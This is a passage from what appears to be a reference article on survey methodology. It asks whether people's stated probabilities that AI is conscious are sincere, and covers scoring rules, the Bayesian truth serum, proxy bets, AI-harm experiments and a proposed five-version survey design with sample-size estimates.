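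The choice of concept can affect answers more than any plausible amount of cheering. Among AI researchers, 41% thought that AI already had perception and awareness, but only 6% thought it had emotions. Two researchers with identical beliefs about AI could easily disagree about whether it is conscious if one takes "conscious" to mean "aware of its surroundings" and the other takes it to include emotions. The public was much more likely than researchers to think that consciousness requires emotions, so it would probably give lower answers to a question that didn't define "conscious", even if the two groups agreed about what AI can perceive and feel.

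Questions that stress pleasure, pain or emotion also get more skeptical answers. Nearly half the public said that AI will never feel pleasure or pain, about twice the share who said it will never have subjective experience. The researchers' median probability that an AI system able to suffer would exist by 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for one with subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasts depend on how a survey defines its terms. But consistent respondents should also give suffering the lower figure, because anything that suffers has experiences, while a system could have experiences without suffering.

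If two groups give different probabilities only because they mean different things by "conscious", the gap should shrink when the survey defines the word. It should nearly vanish when the question is about pain, which people understand in much the same way. If people misreport their beliefs out of concern for AI welfare, the gap should instead widen when the question is about pain, because suffering is the strongest reason to protect AIs.

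### Talking about a character

Someone can also say that a chatbot is sad the way a theatergoer says Hamlet is sad. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023), by a psychologist and a specialist in human–robot interaction, starts from a puzzle.

People talk to social robots as they would to a person or a pet, even though they know the robots are machines. Clark and Fischer propose that people treat a robot as a depiction of a social being, much as they treat a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. A person can attend to the machinery, to the machinery as a portrayal of a character, or to the character itself, and can switch quickly among the three.

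One of Clark and Fischer's examples is a robot called Smooth, which served water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" A woman they call Beth raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms and could not drink. Moments later she talked about it to her companions in Danish, a language it had not used. That would have been rude in front of a real guest. Clark and Fischer think she was playing along with a character and then stepped out of the scene. They also count virtual assistants such as Siri as depictions, so their account extends to chatbots.

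Peters describes a similar attitude, "imaginative affirmation", in which a user imagines that a chatbot is conscious because it makes the conversation more enjoyable. She can do this while believing that it is not conscious. He distinguishes it from acceptance, in which someone adopts a claim as a basis for action without judging it true. For example, a cautious user might treat her chatbot as conscious in case it is. If either user says in a survey that her chatbot is conscious, she may be reporting what she imagines or how she has decided to act, but the researcher will record a belief.

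Critics doubt that depiction explains as much as Clark and Fischer think. Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots *are* depictions and sometimes that people *think of* them as depictions. The second claim is about psychology and needs separate evidence, since a puppet is still a depiction when a small child believes it is alive. Other critics argue that more general mental processes explain the same behavior, without a special way of thinking about depictions. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had earlier proposed, in their "media equation" theory, that people automatically respond to machines socially. In one experiment from this research, people thought a computer knew more about technology than about romance when it had a male voice, and the reverse when it had a female voice. It seems unlikely that they were all deliberately playing along.

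In *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, Carroll (2023) argues that interactive technology blurs the line between a character and the prop that portrays it. People can tell Hamlet from the actor who plays him, and they don't wonder whether a glove puppet has feelings. But the program that portrays a chatbot's character might itself be conscious, so a user may not know where the pretence ends.

Researchers can ask separate questions about the character a chatbot plays and the computer program that writes its messages. Someone who is playing along may agree that her companion misses her when she is away, but should say no when asked whether the program feels anything. Someone who believes the chatbot is conscious should say yes to both questions. So should someone who is misreporting to support other users, since her support counts most on the plain question about the program. Researchers can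 therefore use the answers to identify pretense, but not to distinguish misreporters from believers.

### Careless and joking answers

Some respondents don't read the question. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, 12 of 838 people (1.4%) failed an attention check, and the survey screened them out. Careless people can pass a single check by chance, and if half of them do, about 3% of that sample was careless. Schaffner and Luks's experiment suggests a higher rate, since 3% of nonvoters picked the photograph with the smaller crowd when asked which showed more people. Someone choosing at random would be right half the time, so perhaps 6% of nonvoters were not paying attention.

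Even a few such people matter when the true figure is small. Suppose that 5% of people believe that AI is conscious, and that 4% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random. The share saying "yes" will be

0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 50% = 6.8%.

Random answers account for 2 of those 6.8 points, or almost a third of the apparent believers. If half of all people believed it, the same careless respondents would leave the result at 50%. Scoring matters too, because on Colombatto and Fleming's scale, 99 out of 100 random answers would count as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT.

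Careless answers can also create a gap between groups, especially if one group is small. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 960 read the questions and 40 answer at random. Among the careful readers, 48 use companion apps, and 5% of both users and non-users believe that AI is conscious. Of the 40 careless respondents, about 20 will say that they use companion apps, and about 10 of those 20 will also say that AI is conscious.

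| | Careful readers | Careless respondents | Say AI is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they use companion apps | 48 | 20 | 18% |
| Say they do not | 912 | 20 | 6% |

Companion-app users now seem three times as likely as others to believe in AI consciousness, although the two groups do not actually differ. Anyone who claims that a small online community holds unusual views should first rule out a false difference like this one.

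Jokers distort the result more per person because they read the question and choose the silliest answer. If the 4% had all said "yes" for fun, the total would have been 8.8% instead of 6.8%. Jokes can also be hard to tell from loyalty. Peters mentions a poll in which one in four Americans said that Obama might be the Antichrist, and notes that the conservatives who said so did not panic. He reads their answers as support for their side, but some of them may just have been joking.

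Careless respondents tend to fail attention checks, finish very quickly and contradict themselves, and their errors go in both directions. People who misreport to help their side have to read the question to know which answer helps, so they should pass the checks and err only in that direction. Other questions can identify jokers, since someone who jokingly says that ChatGPT is conscious will probably say the same of a pocket calculator. A loyal campaigner for AI welfare would not want to make the cause look ridiculous by saying that. The calculator question will also misclassify a few sincere respondents, because some philosophers believe that everything is conscious to some degree.

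## Eliciting honest credences without an answer key

Suppose Joan thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI system today is conscious, but would like to report 30% to help her campaign. If someone could later establish the truth, a researcher could set up payments so that exaggerating would cost her money. Economists and psychologists have looked for methods that don't require knowing the truth. Researchers can compare her answer with other people's, ask her to bet on a future event, or observe what she gives up to act on her view. Each method relies on an assumption about how her credence, which researchers can't check, is related to something they can check.

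### What a scoring rule needs

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a person maximizes her expected reward by stating her true credence. The most familiar one is quadratic. Let r be the probability Joan reports, and let x be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. She receives

1 − (x − r)²,

in units of, say, $10. If her credence is p, she expects

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²,

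which rearranges to

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, and that deduction is zero when r = p. If her credence is 10%, she expects $9.10 from reporting 10% and $8.70 from reporting 30%.

The squaring is essential. If the researcher deducted the plain distance between r and x, Joan would expect to earn 1 − p − (1 − 2p)r, which falls as r rises whenever p is below one half. She would earn most by reporting 0%, and so would everyone else who thinks AI consciousness is less likely than not.

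The researcher has to know x to pay Joan. The researcher could promise to pay her once scientists settle the question, but if she thinks there is only a 5% chance she will collect, her expected loss from exaggerating drops from 40 cents to 2 cents.

The promise can also reward the wrong number. Suppose that if AI is conscious, there is a 20% chance that someone will prove it, and if it isn't, a 5% chance that someone will prove that. Joan, whose credence is 10%, then sees a 2% chance of a proof that AI is conscious and a 4.5% chance of a proof that it isn't. She gets paid only if one of these proofs turns up, so she expects to earn the most by reporting the probability that AI is conscious *given* that someone has settled the matter, which is 2/6.5, or about 31%. The payment alone, apart from her campaign, would lead her to report about three times her credence.

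### When people see the formula

People who dislike risk have another reason to misreport their credence. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 50% earns the same amount whether the claim is true or false, so they may move their reports toward 50%. Economists therefore often use the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. In theory, reporting honestly then gives people their best overall chance of winning.

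Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on a question with an obvious answer. Students in Pittsburgh knew the chance that a randomly selected urn was red rather than blue, and only had to report it back. A student who reported q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. When the true chance of red was 80%, the options looked like this:

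| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When the true chance is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point and leaves a student much better off if the unlikely outcome occurs. Many students accepted that trade-off. Students who saw the chances of winning for each report gave false answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students told only that accurate answers gave them the best chance. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the false answers of students who saw the figures tended toward the middle. One student who liked the safety of reporting 75% wrote, "When I felt daring, I would move my guesses a little bit".

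Confusion about the arithmetic explains some of this. The rate of false answers fell to 32.5% when students had a calculator that worked out their overall probability of winning, though that drop could be due to chance. Other students started without the figures and learned their probability of winning after each round. They gave few false answers at first and more as they went along.

The distortion can also hide a difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning a competition. They found the same gap without the figures, but it disappeared when the figures were included.

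Credences about AI consciousness would be especially vulnerable because so many are close to zero. An AI researcher with a credence of 1% who reported 11% would raise her chance of the prize from 2% to 21% if AI was conscious, and lower it by about one percentage point if it wasn't. If half of a group with credences of 1% did this, the group's average reported credence would rise to 6%.

*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such experiments and concludes that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage honest answers. The simplest remedy is to tell people, truthfully, that honest answers pay best, and to give the details only to those who ask. In the 2022 experiment, only one of the 60 students who didn't see the figures asked for them afterward.

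### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec, who works on the psychology of economic decisions, proposed a way around the missing answer key in *Science* in 2004. Under his Bayesian truth serum, each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each one. The first part of her score depends on her own answer, k:

ln(share who chose k / geometric mean of the predicted shares for k).

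The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. Suppose 20% of people say "yes" and the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share is 10%. Each person who said "yes" then scores ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. If the geometric mean prediction for "no" is 90%, each of the 80% who said "no" scores ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12. The serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

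The second part rewards accurate predictions. It adds up, over all the answers,

actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share),

and the researcher can multiply the total by a chosen weight. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less. Predicting 10% "yes" when the result is 20% scores about −0.04. This part is an ordinary proper scoring rule, because the survey itself supplies the answer key.

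It isn't obvious why the first part should reward honesty. Prelec's argument is that a person's own opinion gives her evidence about how common that opinion is. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that either 40% of people privately believe in AI consciousness or only 10% do, and that both are equally likely. Someone who finds that she believes in it has reason to favor the higher figure. By Bayes's rule she now gives it an 80% chance, and she predicts that 34% will say "yes". Someone who doesn't believe in it gives the higher figure a 40% chance and predicts 22%. Each therefore expects other people, on average, to underestimate how common her own opinion is. If everyone else answers honestly, the average scores they can expect from the first part are:

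| Private opinion | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| AI is conscious | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| AI is not conscious | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Honesty is the best strategy for both. The proof requires a sample large enough that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. It also requires that most other people answer honestly, and that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the population and revises them based only on their own opinion.

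The last requirement is doubtful for a subject that divides people into groups that read different things. Martin, the critic of AI companies, is sure that no AI is conscious. But he follows the polls, and he expects 20% of respondents to say "yes" while most of them predict 10%. He therefore expects to score 0.69 for lying and -0.12 for telling the truth. Carol, who is convinced that her chatbot has feelings, also expects 20% to say "yes", but she thinks exaggerated headlines will lead others to predict 40%. She expects to score -0.69 for saying what she believes and 0.29 for denying it. Both understand the formula, but they also know, or think they know, something about other people's mistakes, and the theory assumes that nobody has such knowledge or thinks they have it.

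Coordinated misreporting is a bigger problem for the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 10% of respondents believe in AI consciousness, and everyone predicts that 10% will say "yes". If campaigners who make up another 10% of the sample say "yes" without believing it, the share rises to 20%, and the serum gives each campaigner a score of ln 2 for misreporting. If everyone had expected the campaign, the predictions would have risen to 20% too, and the reward would have vanished. The serum therefore works worst when people misreport out of loyalty and other respondents don't expect it.

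The method also requires respondents to choose from a list of answers, so a survey of credences would have to offer ranges such as "below 1%" and "1% to 5%" instead of letting people name any percentage. Respondents would then have to predict what share of people would choose each range, which is a lot to ask of someone like Joan.

### Psychologists and their own bad habits

The best-known use of the serum was an anonymous survey on research misconduct, which Prelec and two colleagues published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities to ask whether they had engaged in ten questionable practices, and about 36% responded. The researchers told all respondents that they would donate to charity on their behalf. They told one group that the donation would also depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by a scoring system published in *Science*, with more truthful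 answers earning a larger donation. This group got a link to the article but no explanation of the formula.

| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting a surprise finding as one they had predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the result they wanted | 15.6% | 22.5% |
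| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Because the researchers compared ten practices, only the second and third differences were clearly larger than chance. The serum tended to have more effect on practices that psychologists found harder to defend, as we would expect if it reduced false denials. But much of that pattern depended on the few psychologists who admitted to falsifying data.

The psychologists never saw the formula, so the mathematics can't be why they confessed. They may simply have believed that a lie would take money from a charity. A survey on AI consciousness could use a similar message, which is simple to explain but has to be true. But the researchers could interpret more admissions as more honesty only because few people falsely confess to fraud. If the serum raised the average stated probability of AI consciousness from 5% to 8%, nobody could tell which average better reflected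 what respondents believed.

The psychologists also estimated how many of their colleagues had engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it. The second estimate provides another way to calculate the true figure. If 20% admit to something and only half of those who did it would admit it, about 40% did it. The same calculation could reveal embarrassment about machine consciousness. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, at least a quarter of AI researchers put the chance that conscious AI existed in 2024 at 10% or more. If AI researchers estimated that only half of their colleagues who thought so would say so, the calculation would put the true share at about half. This result depends on how accurately researchers judge each other's candor, and their judgments may be based on gossip.

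Researchers can test the serum properly on questions where they know that some answers are false. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) mainly asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, after making up a third of the items. People paid according to their serum scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items, even when the researchers also gave them a financial reason to overclaim. This is the strongest evidence that the serum reduces misreporting. However, few people know their credence in machine consciousness as well as they know whether they have heard of a brand.

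Experimental philosophy is a closer match because it surveys people's intuitions about questions with no agreed answers. In 2021, Philipp Schoenegger argued that the field should adopt the serum and reported that it changed people's answers on agreement scales. He and Steven Verheyen then repeated the test in a preregistered study and found no significant difference between people paid according to the serum and people paid a fixed sum. They did find weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes a person's own. If it does, an experiment on AI consciousness needs a comparison group that makes the predictions without being paid for them.

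### Borrowing other people's predictions

In 2019, Prelec, Jakša Cvitanić and others published a simpler scheme called choice-matching. Joan answers the question and does a second task that the researcher can score, such as predicting how many people will say "yes". Her pay depends partly on her own score and partly on the average score of the people who gave the same answer. She therefore wants to be grouped with people who predict well. If she thinks her own prediction is the best available, she will expect those people to be the ones who think like her.

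In the earlier example, believers predicted 34% "yes" and doubters predicted 22%. If the researcher deducts the squared error from respondents' pay, a doubter who says "yes" is paid according to the 34% prediction, which she thinks is too high. Lying lowers her expected pay by the squared difference between the two predictions, (0.34 − 0.22)², or 0.0144 of the amount at stake. A believer who says "no" has the same expected loss, which is about 14 cents when $10 is at stake.

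Choice-matching works in small samples and is easier to explain than a ratio of logarithms. But the penalty disappears if believers and doubters make the same predictions, and it can turn into a reward if one side is better informed. If Carol suspects that skeptics read more polls than her friends on the forum do, she has a reason to answer as a skeptic and share in their scores. *Collective Revelation* describes another mechanism that works without an answer key. Unlike choice-matching and the truth serum, it is also designed to give more weight to better-informed experts.

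In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts that nobody can check for decades. The organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard at finding the truth, their best way to predict its median is to do the same. On questions whose answers became known, Karger and colleagues found that this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

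The method works only if forecasters expect each other to answer honestly. Otherwise it rewards them for matching each other's answers, just as a prize for matching a panel of neuroscientists rewards guessing what the panel will say. If AI researchers expect each other to answer 1% because it is the respectable answer, they will all write 1%, even if everyone privately thinks 10%.

It could still be useful to ask people what probability they expect others to give, alongside an ordinary question about their own. If people's own unpaid answers cluster tightly around the figure they expect from others, conformity becomes a more plausible explanation, while wide differences suggest that people are willing to disagree with the group.

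### What each group expected the other to say

Dreksler and colleagues already have some of the data these methods need. AI researchers and members of the public guessed the typical answer of each group for 2034.

| Who guessed | Whose median | Typical guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI researchers | 50% | 25% |
| AI researchers | Public | 50% | 30% |
| Public | AI researchers | 50% | 25% |
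| Public | Public | 40% | 30% |

All four guesses were too high, so low probabilities were more common than people expected. The truth serum would therefore probably have given low answers high scores. Honest skeptics and people who entered 0% out of contempt for the industry would have scored equally well, because the score doesn't depend on the reason for an answer.

We can't calculate the actual scores because the serum needs a prediction for every range of answers. We can tell little from a guess at the median about how many people the respondent expects to choose, for example, "below 5%". The survey also didn't ask people to predict answers about 2024.

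The data could, however, test the serum's assumption that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. If they do, those who give higher probabilities should also guess higher medians. In this survey, 269 researchers and 385 members of the public guessed medians for 2034, and anyone with the individual responses could check whether their guesses rise with their own answers. The published comparison covers only the totals. A strong relationship would support the assumption, but it wouldn't prove sincerity, because a campaigner who exaggerates her own answer might exaggerate her guess too.

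On average, each group expected the other to be more inclined to believe in AI consciousness. Researchers' guesses averaged 44% for their colleagues and 53% for the public, while the public's averaged 44% for people like themselves and 48% for researchers. Respondents who named years showed the same tendency. Both groups correctly guessed 2050 as their own group's typical year for a 50% chance, but researchers typically guessed 2040 for the public, and the public typically guessed 2035 for researchers. A researcher who wanted to look more sober than the public would therefore have had a reason to answer low.

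But the large errors appeared only in the percentages. If researchers had greatly overestimated their colleagues' conviction, they should also have guessed too early a year for them. That strengthens the suspicion that many guesses of 50% meant "no idea".

### Bets on something people can check

Another approach is to ask about an event that is related to AI consciousness and that everyone will be able to observe. Let C be the claim that some AI system today is conscious. Let E be the event that, by the end of 2030, most members of a named panel of consciousness scientists say in a poll that some AI system is probably conscious. Joan's credence in E should be

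P(E) = P(E|C)P(C) + P(E|not C)(1 − P(C)),

where P(E|C) is the probability of E if C is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of E if C is false. Suppose she gives E a 60% chance if AI is conscious and a 30% chance if it isn't. The equation then becomes

P(C) = (P(E) − 0.3) / 0.3.

A researcher can pay a respondent for an accurate forecast of E in 2031. If the respondent bets as though E has a 33% chance, her credence in AI consciousness must be 10%.

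The calculation is sensitive to rounding. Someone who rounds 33% to 35% appears to have a credence of 17%, and someone who rounds it to 30% appears to have a credence of zero. If the two conditional probabilities are equal, the equation gives no information about C. For example, Martin may think that scientists follow fashion and that E has a 33% chance whether or not any AI is conscious. His bet would be identical to Joan's, although his credence is 0%.

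Joan can also exaggerate without losing money by misreporting her conditional probabilities. The researcher will find out whether E happens, and can pay her for an accurate forecast of it. But the researcher also needs her probabilities for E if AI is conscious and if it isn't, and can't fully check those without knowing whether AI is conscious. If Joan bets honestly at 33% but claims that E would have only a 20% chance if AI weren't conscious, the formula gives her a credence of (0.33 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or about 33%, which is triple her real credence.

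A proxy bet is a more reliable test of exaggeration about the proxy itself than about consciousness. If campaigners give E a 50% chance without payment and 33% with it, payment has changed their answers about E, and we can see that without conditional probabilities. They might well exaggerate about consciousness too, but that is a further inference. The bets on Donald Trump's return to office had the same limit.

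A proxy question can be far removed from AI consciousness, as the most famous bet about consciousness shows. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. In June 2023 they agreed that nobody had, and Koch paid. Chalmers later co-authored the survey by Dreksler and colleagues.

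The bet worked because both men accepted the terms and could agree on the outcome, even though the word "clear" left room for argument. But a pollster could have learned almost nothing from it about either man's views on machine consciousness. Koch expected neuroscience to succeed, yet he favors a theory on which ordinary digital computers are not conscious, however well they imitate us. Someone else might expect the search in the brain to fail and still think that AI is conscious. In the equation, the two conditional probabilities are close to equal. The stake was also small compared with the publicity, and a case of wine may be a cheap way for a scientist betting under his own name to show confidence in his field.

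### Choices that cost something

A bet requires someone to settle it, but one experiment tested a belief by offering a later payment that would be worthless if the belief were true. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) studied members of a group who expected the world to end on May 21, 2011. The researchers offered them a choice between $5 right away and a larger sum, up to $500, payable after that date. Almost all of them took the $5. Someone who chooses $5 over $500 acts as if she has less than a 1% chance of being around to spend the $500. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the beliefs were extreme and sincere, and that larger prizes did not change what people chose.

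This is hard to dismiss as empty talk, but two other explanations remain. Some members may have distrusted strangers who promised to pay them later. Others may have had doubts but thought that planning for June would be a failure of faith. Augenblick and colleagues compare religious faith to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly cost. An offer of $500 would be too small to reveal doubt in someone who reasons this way.

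No payment in dollars works this way for AI consciousness, because Joan can spend her money equally well whether or not a chatbot feels anything. Harming an AI system comes closer, because if the system can suffer, the person who hurts it has caused suffering even if nobody ever finds out. Anyone who cares about suffering therefore has a stake in whether the system can suffer.

*Moral Concern for AI* reports an experiment of this kind in which 498 US participants played three rounds of an economic game with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, a participant could harm the AI for a small bonus or refrain. The AI vividly simulated suffering if harmed and expressed gratitude if not. Participants were generally skeptical that AI can suffer. People who were certain that AI cannot suffer and cared only about money would have harmed it in all three rounds, but participants did so in 1.4 rounds on average.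 They became less willing to harm it in later rounds.

Participants' reluctance to harm the AI could mean that they give AI suffering more credence than they admit. It could also mean that they dislike reading descriptions of agony or don't want to look cruel to the researchers. Participants who scored higher on measures of selfishness and psychopathy harmed the AI more often, while women and older people harmed it less. Those results suggest differences in character at least as much as differences in belief. An earlier experiment, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, put 394 people in a similar game with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be able to suffer. That claim might raise a participant's credence, or just make the cruel option more awkward to choose.

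A researcher could distinguish discomfort from belief by having some participants play against a simple program that displays the AI's words from a fixed script. If participants spare the program as often as they spare the AI, their reluctance probably has little to do with beliefs about consciousness.

Varying the bonus would show how much money a person will give up to spare the AI, but not her credence, because that amount is her credence multiplied by the value she puts on preventing the harm. Suppose she would pay $5 to prevent some amount of suffering if she were sure it was real. With a credence of 10%, she should spare the AI whenever the bonus is below 50 cents. So should someone with a credence of 50% who would pay only $1 to prevent the same suffering.

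A second choice could help to separate the two. If the same person would give up at most $5 to spare a rat a similar pain, which she is sure the rat would feel, then a limit of 50 cents for the AI implies a credence of 10%, assuming she thinks both pains would matter equally. If she cares half as much about pain in a machine, the same limit implies a credence of 20%.

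## A survey that could tell the explanations apart

Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether people mean the probabilities they give for AI consciousness. Searches of the web, preprint archives and PubMed found no study on the subject that paid people for accurate or honest answers, asked a randomly chosen group to be honest, or used truth-serum scoring. The searches did not cover list experiments, so one may exist.

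The closest result is a side finding from Colombatto and colleagues, who asked 410 people to rate how conscious ChatGPT is, from 1 to 100, and also gave them an advice-taking task. People who did the task first rated it 24.2 on average, compared with 18.7 for people who gave the rating first. The difference was barely significant, and a Bayesian analysis found no clear evidence for it. But if an advice-taking task can move the average by five points, a survey measuring the effect of an honesty request has to keep everything else before the question the same.

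### Five versions of one question

The following design is original to this reference, and nobody has run it. It needs two groups whose answers might differ out of loyalty. Supporters and opponents of legal protection for AI systems would fit, because a higher probability of AI consciousness helps the case for protection. Researchers could identify them by asking a large panel, in a survey on many topics, whether AI systems should have any legal protection. A month later, they would invite equal numbers from each group to a new survey without naming its subject. The groups have to be fixed in advance because a request for honesty or a payment might otherwise change who identifies as a supporter.

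Everyone reads a definition of subjective experience and then the question: how likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that any AI system available today has it? After a 20-second pause, respondents enter a whole number and say how sure they are. They also guess what share of the other respondents chose each of six ranges, such as "1% to 5%". The truth serum needs these guesses, and everyone makes them to keep the versions comparable. Chance decides which version each person sees:

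1. **Plain question.** Nothing is added.
2. **Honesty request.** Respondents first read a request to report what they believe, whatever they feel about AI companies or AI rights.
3. **Early payment.** Before the question, respondents learn that they can earn a bonus under a scoring method designed to reward truthful answers.
4. **Late payment.** Respondents get the same message after the 20-second pause, just before they enter a number.
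5. **Attitude first.** Respondents first say how much they care about the welfare of AI systems and what they think of the companies that make them.

About six weeks later, everyone answers the plain question again.

The truth serum is one of many possible scoring methods. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) examines more than 25 and notes that researchers now find it hard to choose one, or to decide whether to use one at all. The serum suits this survey because psychologists have already used it with a short message and no formula. But respondents may not believe they will be paid for honesty. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, tested whether an interim payment would make the serum more effective. The late-payment version can't include one, because an earlier bonus would give away the surprise.

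### What each explanation predicts

Supporters and opponents will probably answer the plain question differently, but that gap alone does little to tell the explanations apart, because someone who sincerely thinks AI systems have experiences has a reason to want them protected. How much the gap changes from one version to another is more informative. In the table below, an asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other explanation shares in the same column. The last column covers people who saw the plain question both times.

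| If the gap comes from | Honesty request | Early payment | Late payment | Attitude first | Same person, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Shrinks* | Shrinks* | Shrinks* | No change* | Similar answer* |
| Congenial inference | Shrinks* | Shrinks* | No change* | No change* | Answer drifts |
| Response substitution | Shrinks* | Shrinks* | Shrinks* | Shrinks | Similar answer* |
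| Guessing | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* | Answer jumps around |
| Sincere disagreement | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* | Similar answer* |

No single version could identify the cause, because 19 of the 20 cells about the gap have an asterisk, but no two rows are the same overall. Late payment distinguishes misreporting from congenial inference because it comes after respondents have done their reasoning. The attitude questions distinguish response substitution from misreporting, and asking again distinguishes people who disagree from people who guess.

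Suppose supporters average 30% and opponents 10% on the plain question, and the gaps come out like this:

| Version | Gap |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 20 points |
| Honesty request | 18 |
| Attitude first | 18 |
| Late payment | 15 |
| Early payment | 12 |

Late payment removes five points from the gap, which is the combined effect of misreporting and response substitution. The attitude questions remove two, so substitution accounts for two of the five points and misreporting for the other three. Early payment removes another three points, which is the estimate for congenial inference. The remaining 12 points are sincere disagreement or guesses that lean toward the respondent's own side.

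This arithmetic assumes that the causes add up and that each treatment removes all of what it targets. The political experiments give little reason to expect treatments to work that well, so three points of misreporting would be closer to a minimum. Some cells are also less certain than they look. An honesty request may not reduce congenial inference if people take it to mean only "don't lie". The attitude questions could widen the gap by reminding people which side they are on. Late payment might make a few respondents reconsider their answers, and some congenial inference would then be counted as misreporting. People with no opinion might try to win the bonus by choosing a number they expect to be popular, which would shrink a gap that came from guessing.

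The second round also helps interpret the paid versions. A supporter who misreports has reason to return to her exaggerated figure once the bonus is gone. If the payment instead made her think harder, she may remember some of her reasoning and stay closer to her paid answer. But people like to be consistent, so a misreporter might also stick to her paid answer just because she remembers it.

### How many people it takes

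The quantity to estimate is a change in a gap, which means comparing four averages: supporters and opponents, each with and without the treatment. If N people are divided equally among these four cells and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/(N/4), or 4σ²/N. The variances of four independent averages add up, so the change in the gap has a variance of 16σ²/N and a standard error of 4σ/√N. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires the true change, δ, to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8 × 4σ/√N and solving for N gives

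N ≈ 125σ²/δ².

In the public sample that Dreksler and colleagues surveyed, the standard deviation of the probabilities for 2024 was 23.7 percentage points, so σ = 0.237. The table uses the unrounded constant, 125.6.

| Change in the gap | One treatment and the plain question | All five versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 700 people | 1,800 people |
| 5 points | 2,800 | 7,100 |
| 2.5 points | 11,300 | 28,200 |

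The treatments in studies of politics removed about a quarter of the gap between groups. If that pattern holds here and supporters and opponents differ by 20 points, five points is a reasonable guess at the effect. If they differ by only ten, the effect would be 2.5 points, and detecting it would take four times as many participants. The sample would also need to be larger if answers vary more. Ratings of ChatGPT in Colombatto and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 27.7, which would raise the sample needed to detect a five-point effect from 2,800 to about 3,900.

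Telling misreporting from congenial inference requires the most respondents. If early payment removes five points and late payment removes half of that, detecting the 2.5-point difference would take 11,300 people for those two versions alone. Honesty requests removed only about two points of bias in the political experiments, and detecting a change that small in the gap would take about 17,600 people. Finding no effect of an honesty request in a survey of 2,800 would therefore be very weak evidence about honesty.

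Researchers should run a smaller study before testing all five versions. They could begin with 2,800 people, half of whom get the plain question and half the early payment. If the gap hardly changes, they have little reason to pay 20,000 more people to find out why.

### Surveying the people with something to lose

AI researchers with public positions have more reason to misreport than most people, but there are few of them. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers' answers for 2024 had a standard deviation of 22.4 points. If all 582 researchers had been divided equally among four cells, the smallest detectable change would have been about 10 points. With the 265 researchers who contributed probabilities to the published analysis, it would have been about 15 points.

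Detecting a five-point change would take about 2,500 researchers. At the 2024 survey's response rate of 6.2%, recruiting them would take about 40,000 invitations. Giving each participant a $50 voucher would cost about $125,000.

A more efficient design surveys each researcher twice. Everyone first answers the question without payment, and weeks later half answer it again the same way and half answer it with early payment. If a person's two unpaid answers have a correlation of 0.8, the change between them has 40% of the variance of a single answer. With 582 researchers, the smallest detectable change in the gap falls from about ten points to between six and seven. However, people who remember their first number may repeat it, which would hide an effect of the payment.

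Researchers may also all shift their answers in the same direction. If biologically minded and functionalist researchers both report 1% but privately think 10%, for fear of looking foolish, the gap between them is zero with or without payment. Anyone running the survey should therefore also compare the overall averages with and without payment. This needs only a quarter as many people, because it compares two averages of N/2 people each rather than four of N/4. A sample of 582 researchers would be enough to detect a shift of about five points.

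Anonymity is hard to arrange because researchers have to link each person's two answers and pay her. A separate company could hold the names and pass on only code numbers, and the bonus could go to charity. In a small field, a job title, a country and a specialty may be enough to identify someone, so asking for fewer such details would help. But anonymity also removes some of the pressure that the survey is meant to study. A researcher who writes 10% in private might still say 1% at a conference, and her anonymous answer would not show how much being at a conference changes what she says.

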